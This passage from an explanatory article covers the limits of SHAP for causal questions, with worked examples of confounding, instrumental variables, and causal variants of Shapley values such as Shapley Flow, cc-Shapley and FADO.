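When a confounder is hidden, even a supposedly harmless control, one that influences only the feature of interest, increases bias. Cinelli and colleagues show that in a linear model it multiplies the existing bias by 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of the feature's variation that the control accounts for. If differences in representatives' generosity account for half the variation in discounts, controlling for the representative doubles the bias from product need, because it removes variation unrelated to need and leaves the variation that reflects it.

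The article's rule is therefore too broad. It suits an analyst choosing among a few features whose place in the graph is nearly certain, but it is risky for someone with hundreds of columns. Hünermund and colleagues recommend smaller models in which the analyst can defend every control. Sometimes the estimate is biased whether or not the analyst controls for a feature. This would be true of webinar attendance if it also raised renewals directly, because it would then be a confounder as well as a collider. For such cases, Cinelli and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong the hidden influences would have to be to change the conclusion.

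### Finding randomness when a confounder is hidden

If nobody can measure product need or a good stand-in for it, Lundberg and colleagues say the company can learn the effect of discounts only by creating or finding variation in discounts that is unrelated to need. A randomized experiment creates this variation directly. If a coin toss decides who gets the larger discount, need is on average the same in both groups, and δ in the formula above is zero.

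A company often cannot impose a treatment but can encourage it at random. In the article's example, it emails some customers to suggest a new product feature. The email is then an instrumental variable, meaning that it changes whether people use the feature but affects renewal in no other way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the email raises use of the feature from 20% to 30% and renewal from 50% to 52%. The two-point rise in renewal must come from the 10% of customers whom the email persuaded to use the feature, so the feature raised their chance of renewing by 2/10, or 20 percentage points. If the email also reminded people that their subscription was about to expire, this estimate would wrongly include the reminder's effect.

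Dillon describes a case at the travel site TripAdvisor, which wanted to know whether membership makes people use the site more. It could not force anyone to join, so it offered a random group of users a one-click sign-up. People who join on their own may be keener travellers, but the random offer was unrelated to keenness. Comparing users who got the offer with those who did not gave an average effect of membership and showed which users responded most.

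The subscription simulator also contains a possible instrument. Up to 25 percentage points of each discount come from a random draw, and a company that had recorded the draw could use it to remove the bias from its estimate of the effect without knowing any customer's need. The effect would still be hard to detect with 10,000 customers, because going from the smallest draw to the largest raises renewals by only about 1.5 percentage points, which is roughly the standard error.

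Difference-in-differences suits a treatment that reaches some groups before others. If renewals rise from 60% to 66% in a region that gets a new discount scheme and from 50% to 52% in a region still waiting for it, the estimated effect is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. The method works even if customers in one region need the product more, as long as renewals would have changed equally in both regions without the scheme.

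Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a sharp cut-off for treatment. In the article's example, customers receive a treatment if their revenue exceeds $5,000 a month. Customers at $4,990 and $5,010 should be nearly alike except for the treatment, so a jump in renewals at the cut-off is evidence of the treatment's effect. The estimate applies only near the cut-off, and it fails if customers can adjust their revenue to qualify.

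### SHAP inside a causal analysis

In his interview, Lundberg endorsed using SHAP to describe how an estimated treatment effect varies across people. EconML has a built-in function for this, which calculates SHAP values for the estimated effect instead of a predicted outcome. A marketing team could use these values to see why the model estimates that a discount would work better for one customer than for another.

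The article's warning also applies when SHAP values are used to explain how an estimated effect varies between users. TripAdvisor's results distinguish users by traits such as having an iPhone, but a larger effect among iPhone users would not mean that giving people iPhones makes membership more effective. Any error in the estimated effect also carries over to the SHAP values. If customers' unmeasured need for the product has made the estimated effect of discounts negative, the SHAP values will divide that incorrect estimate among the features.

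Explanations of predictive models also do not show which variables caused confounding. Brockschmidt and colleagues proposed ConfoundingSHAP in May 2026 to identify these variables. In a hypothetical example of confounding, half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and a drug raises everyone's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, from 40% to 50% for severe cases and from 80% to 90% for mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. As a result, 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 72% of untreated patients. In this raw comparison, the drug appears to lower the recovery rate by 14 points when it actually raises it by 10, an error of −24 points.

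| What the Shapley calculation explains | Credit to severity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A severe patient's chance of getting the drug | +30 |
| A severe patient's chance of recovery without the drug | −20 |
| The drug's effect on a severe patient | 0 |
| The confounding bias in the raw comparison | −24 |

The third row attributes nothing to severity because the drug helps both groups equally, even though severity is the only reason the raw comparison is wrong. ConfoundingSHAP calculates the last row. When there are several variables, their values in that row add up to the difference between the raw comparison and the fully adjusted one. Brockschmidt and colleagues caution that a variable with a value of zero is not necessarily harmless, because it may increase the bias alongside some controls and reduce it alongside others.

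## How published studies use SHAP, and attempts to make it causal

Researchers often use SHAP in the way Lundberg and his co-authors warned against. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), Ragodos, Wang and colleagues examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, a tool that fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, to explain a predictive model. In 63 of them (42%), researchers used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data and not just about the model. The wording in another 15% could be read as doing the same.

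Some of these conclusions were advice. One team told hotel managers which factors drive guest satisfaction, and another wanted policymakers to increase the features with high SHAP values. A third proposed a predictive model with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression. Judging by the survey's figures, such conclusions were only slightly more common in leading journals (about 48 of 109 papers, or 44%) than elsewhere (about 15 of 41, or 37%).

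The count covers business research from 2018 to 2024, so it does not show the rate in medicine or other fields. The sample is also not random, because Ragodos and colleagues worked through more than 700 search results until they had 150 papers that used one of the tools.

### Three tests on simulated loans

Ragodos and colleagues then tested whether such conclusions are likely to be right. They judged them against the marginal effect, which is the change in the outcome associated with a one-unit increase in a feature. They point out that a marginal effect is causal only under further assumptions, such as no omitted variables, so this standard is lower than the one in the 2021 article.

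Their tests match the claims they found in the papers. They checked whether a feature's SHAP value has the same sign as its marginal effect, whether SHAP ranks the features in the right order, and whether the top-ranked features have the largest effects.

They simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features and a linear rule for approval, and trained a neural network that predicted 86% of decisions correctly. Across 100 applicants, SHAP did no better than random numbers at identifying the signs and ranking of the features' effects. One married applicant got a negative SHAP value for being married, although marriage slightly raises the chance of approval in the simulation. In 100 more datasets with independent features and no noise, SHAP values generally had the wrong sign more than half the time once there were more than 20 features.

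The results for signs look worse than they are. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is proportional to the feature's distance from its average, so if the feature raises the outcome, everyone below average gets a negative value. If the feature is symmetrically distributed, that is half of all people, and even a perfect explanation of a perfect model would pass the sign test only about 50% of the time.

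A SHAP plot sets each person's SHAP value for a feature against their value of that feature, and its slope shows the direction of the effect. Lundberg and his co-authors read their plots this way. The sign test is fair for some of the surveyed papers, which instead took a positive SHAP value to mean that the variable promotes the outcome, or recommended features whose average SHAP value was positive. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP values average zero across the data.

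The most effective fix that Ragodos and colleagues propose is to divide each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average, which recovers the slope in a linear model. In the loan data, this raised the correlation between the SHAP ranking and the true ranking from near 0 to about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect. But the signs for marriage and having a cosigner became less accurate. Marriage makes a cosigner more likely in this simulation, and the network had not separated their effects. Errors remained even when the model predicted almost perfectly.

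A network with two hidden units instead of 100 predicted almost as well and gave more accurate explanations. Averaging over ten networks improved LIME but not SHAP. On real home loan data, the adjusted SHAP values agreed better with the coefficients of a published logistic regression for ten of twelve features. But that regression is also a model, so the agreement does not show that either describes the applicants correctly.

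None of these fixes addresses hidden confounding. In the subscription business, dividing the SHAP values for Discount by the distance from the average would return the same misleading negative slope. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses about data but should not be used to confirm them.

### Misreadings in applied papers

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026), Sarpong and Commey list three causal misreadings that they say have appeared in published papers, though they neither count nor cite examples. The misreadings are that a feature caused a prediction, that one more unit of a feature would change the prediction by the feature's attribution (its SHAP value, for instance), and that a feature with a larger attribution matters more for the underlying phenomenon.

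The claim about one more unit is wrong even as a description of the model, as Bob's missed payments showed in the credit score example. The claim that a feature caused the prediction is closer to the truth, since the inputs do determine the output, but a feature can get credit for an effect it has only in combination with another. The claim about the underlying phenomenon is most likely to lead a company or hospital into a bad decision, because it is about the world rather than the model.

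Sarpong and Commey recommend that people who want causal answers use Shapley values that build in a causal graph. Their ten-item reporting checklist covers the baseline, the averaging method and the known failure modes, but has no separate item for the graph.

### Ranking genes for further tests

Lundberg had already worked on ways to make Shapley values more informative about the world. He and his co-authors argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) that the choice between marginal and conditional averaging depends on the purpose. Marginal averaging suits a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know what the bank's model does. A biologist cares less about a particular model than about the process that produced the data.

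For the biologist's case, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and picked 40 genes at random as causes. They simulated the drug response as the sum of those 40 genes plus noise. They then trained a lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their SHAP values. A random ranking would place about four true causes in the first 100. Both kinds of SHAP value did better than that, and conditional averaging recovered more causes than marginal averaging.

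Many genes rise and fall together. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and if it drops the true cause, marginal averaging gives that gene no credit. Conditional averaging gives it a share because it is correlated with the gene that lasso kept. Chen and colleagues got similar results with marginal averaging by switching to an elastic net, a regression that itself spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, while preparation for the conditional values took six hours. Much of the benefit therefore comes from spreading credit rather than from anything specific to Shapley values.

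This result is compatible with the 2021 warning, mainly because of how Chen and colleagues built the response. It depended only on measured genes, so there was no hidden confounder, and it affected none of the columns. In a real patient, an unmeasured process might change both a gene's activity and the response to a drug. Conditional averaging would then credit the gene and other genes correlated with it.

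The ranking was also meant to choose genes "for further testing". If a wrong gene ranks near the top, a laboratory runs one unnecessary experiment, which will reveal the mistake. A company that changes its discounts because of a SHAP plot has not run an experiment first.

### Shapley Flow: crediting the arrows of a causal graph

Neither form of averaging uses a causal graph. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) starts from a causal graph that the user supplies and divides the credit among its arrows instead of among the features. The paper's example is a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, which both wet the pavement. The model receives all four features but uses only the sprinkler and the wetness of the pavement.

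Marginal SHAP gives the season no credit, although changing the season would change the prediction. Asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier method that takes causal order into account, give the season all the credit, which hides the sprinkler's role.

An example with invented numbers shows what Shapley Flow does instead. Suppose the model's score is 10 × sprinkler + 50 × wetness, and wetness is 0.8 × sprinkler + 0.6 × rain. When the season changes from wet to dry, the sprinkler goes from 0 to 1 and rain goes from 1 to 0, so the score rises from 30 to 50.

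| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Season → sprinkler | +50 |
| Season → rain | −30 |
| Sprinkler → wetness | +40 |
| Rain → wetness | −30 |
| Sprinkler → score | +10 |
| Wetness → score | +10 |

The credit flowing into a feature equals the credit flowing out. For example, the sprinkler receives 50 from the season and passes 40 to wetness and 10 directly to the score. Marginal SHAP would show only the last two rows. In more complicated models, the result depends on the order in which the arrows become active, so Shapley Flow averages over the permitted orders.

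In tests on linear models, Wang and colleagues recovered both direct and indirect effects without error, while marginal SHAP recovered only the direct ones. The graph they gave their method also defined the correct answers, so the tests confirm that the calculation works but not that the graph is right. For a health survey, they drew the graph themselves and called it an oversimplification. The survey results also complicate the case for conditional averaging. For one person, conditional averaging gave age a negative value, as if being older protected against death, because it credited age with information from correlated blood measurements.

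Shapley Flow needs a complete causal graph, and it still explains the model's output. With a correct graph, it can show how a change of season would affect the model's slipperiness score. Whether that explanation also applies to people actually slipping depends on how well the score matches the real pavement.

### cc-Shapley: breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, aim at the real outcome instead. In their example, a doctor measures blood glucose to find out whether a patient has diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The simulated reading is

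glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on diabetes and is unrelated to it.

Glucose is a collider here, because breakfast and diabetes both raise it. Among patients with a glucose reading of 135, the probability of diabetes calculated from the equation is 98% after a carbohydrate intake of 40, 66% after 60 and 7% after 80. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so there is less reason to suspect diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates negative credit, which a careless reader could take to mean that a big breakfast is healthy.

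The cc-Shapley method changes how the other features enter the calculation. When it assesses carbohydrates, it treats the glucose level as set by an outside intervention instead of observed. A level set this way gives no information about diabetes or breakfast, so the false link disappears. For a patient with a glucose reading of 135 and a carbohydrate intake of 80, the values are as follows.

| | Conditional Shapley value, in percentage points | cc-Shapley value, in percentage points |
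|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrates | −14.8 | 0 |
| Glucose | +7.1 | +7.1 |
| Sum | −7.7 | +7.1 |

The conditional values add up to the difference between this patient's 7% and the average of 15%. Martin and Haufe give up this property in their cc-Shapley values to remove the false link.

cc-Shapley needs the causal graph and assumes there are no hidden confounders. Even then, its values are not effects of interventions, because it intervenes on the other features but only observes the one it is assessing. Glucose still gets credit, although it is a consequence of diabetes and lowering the reading would not cure the disease. In the subscription business, Ad spend would still get credit for its raw correlation with renewal.

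A 2022 method called do-Shapley sets the assessed feature as well. It also requires causal knowledge and concerns the real outcome, and it gives both features zero in the breakfast example. Martin and Haufe consider this a flaw because they want a measure that identifies glucose as informative, but zero is the right answer for a doctor deciding what to change. Causal Shapley values, introduced in 2020, use the same interventions but explain the model's output. They again give a large breakfast negative credit, because the model lowers its estimate when the carbohydrate entry rises.

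### Learning causes without a supplied graph

Few analysts have a causal graph they trust, so some researchers try to learn one from the data. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, use statistical tests to find which features become unrelated once others are held fixed, build possible graphs from the results, and estimate the strength of each arrow. They assume that no hidden variables influence the data.

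In the simulated example for Causal SHAP, smoking and stress raise both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking, while coffee has no effect on the risk. A standard version of SHAP credited coffee with 1.95 and smoking with 3.24. Causal SHAP gave coffee zero because it multiplies each feature's credit by the feature's estimated causal strength, then rescales the results to add up to the model's prediction. A feature with no causal path to the outcome therefore gets zero even if the model relies on it heavily. The result is presented as an explanation of the prediction, but the zero for coffee would be wrong if the model used coffee to make that prediction.

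Ng and colleagues checked how quickly the model's predictions improved on two medical datasets as they added features in order of importance. This test measures how useful the features are for prediction, so it cannot show whether the learned causes were real.

In *FADO* (November 2026), Flaxman, Carr and colleagues drop Shapley values. For each feature, their method estimates how much the real outcome would change, on average, if someone moved the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. They generated artificial datasets from eleven families of causal models, calculated the true effects, and trained a neural network to predict those effects from the data table alone, without a causal graph from the user.

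They tested it on new datasets from simulated causal models. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true effects for datasets with five features. LiNGAM is an older method that infers the direction of causation in linear data from the shape of the noise.

| | Linear, normal noise | Linear, non-normal noise | Hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Double ML | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
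| LiNGAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| FADO | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Flaxman and colleagues applied double ML to every feature in turn, without a causal graph to guide the choice of controls. The method goes wrong when used this way, so its low score does not undermine its use in the previous section.

FADO's causal assumptions are in its training data. When noise is normally distributed or a confounder is hidden, several causal models can produce the same table. Flaxman and colleagues show that the ideal version of their method then returns an average over those models, weighted by how common they were in training. If nobody recorded product need, FADO's estimate for discounts would depend partly on which kinds of business the researchers chose to simulate.

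On real data from 124 randomized trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results, compared with 0.96 for a method designed for the purpose. But in a randomized trial, simply comparing the two groups already gives this effect.

Flaxman and colleagues also used data from an experiment in which a retailer emailed a random group of customers and recorded who visited its website. They added some misleading columns, including a copy of the outcome with noise added. SHAP ranked that copy as the most important feature. FADO also gave it a large effect, +1.03, although changing the copy could not make anyone visit the site. FADO estimated the effect of the email, the only column whose effect the experiment had measured, at −0.01, with an interval that included zero. An analyst who knew where the copied column came from would have deleted it before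 running either method.
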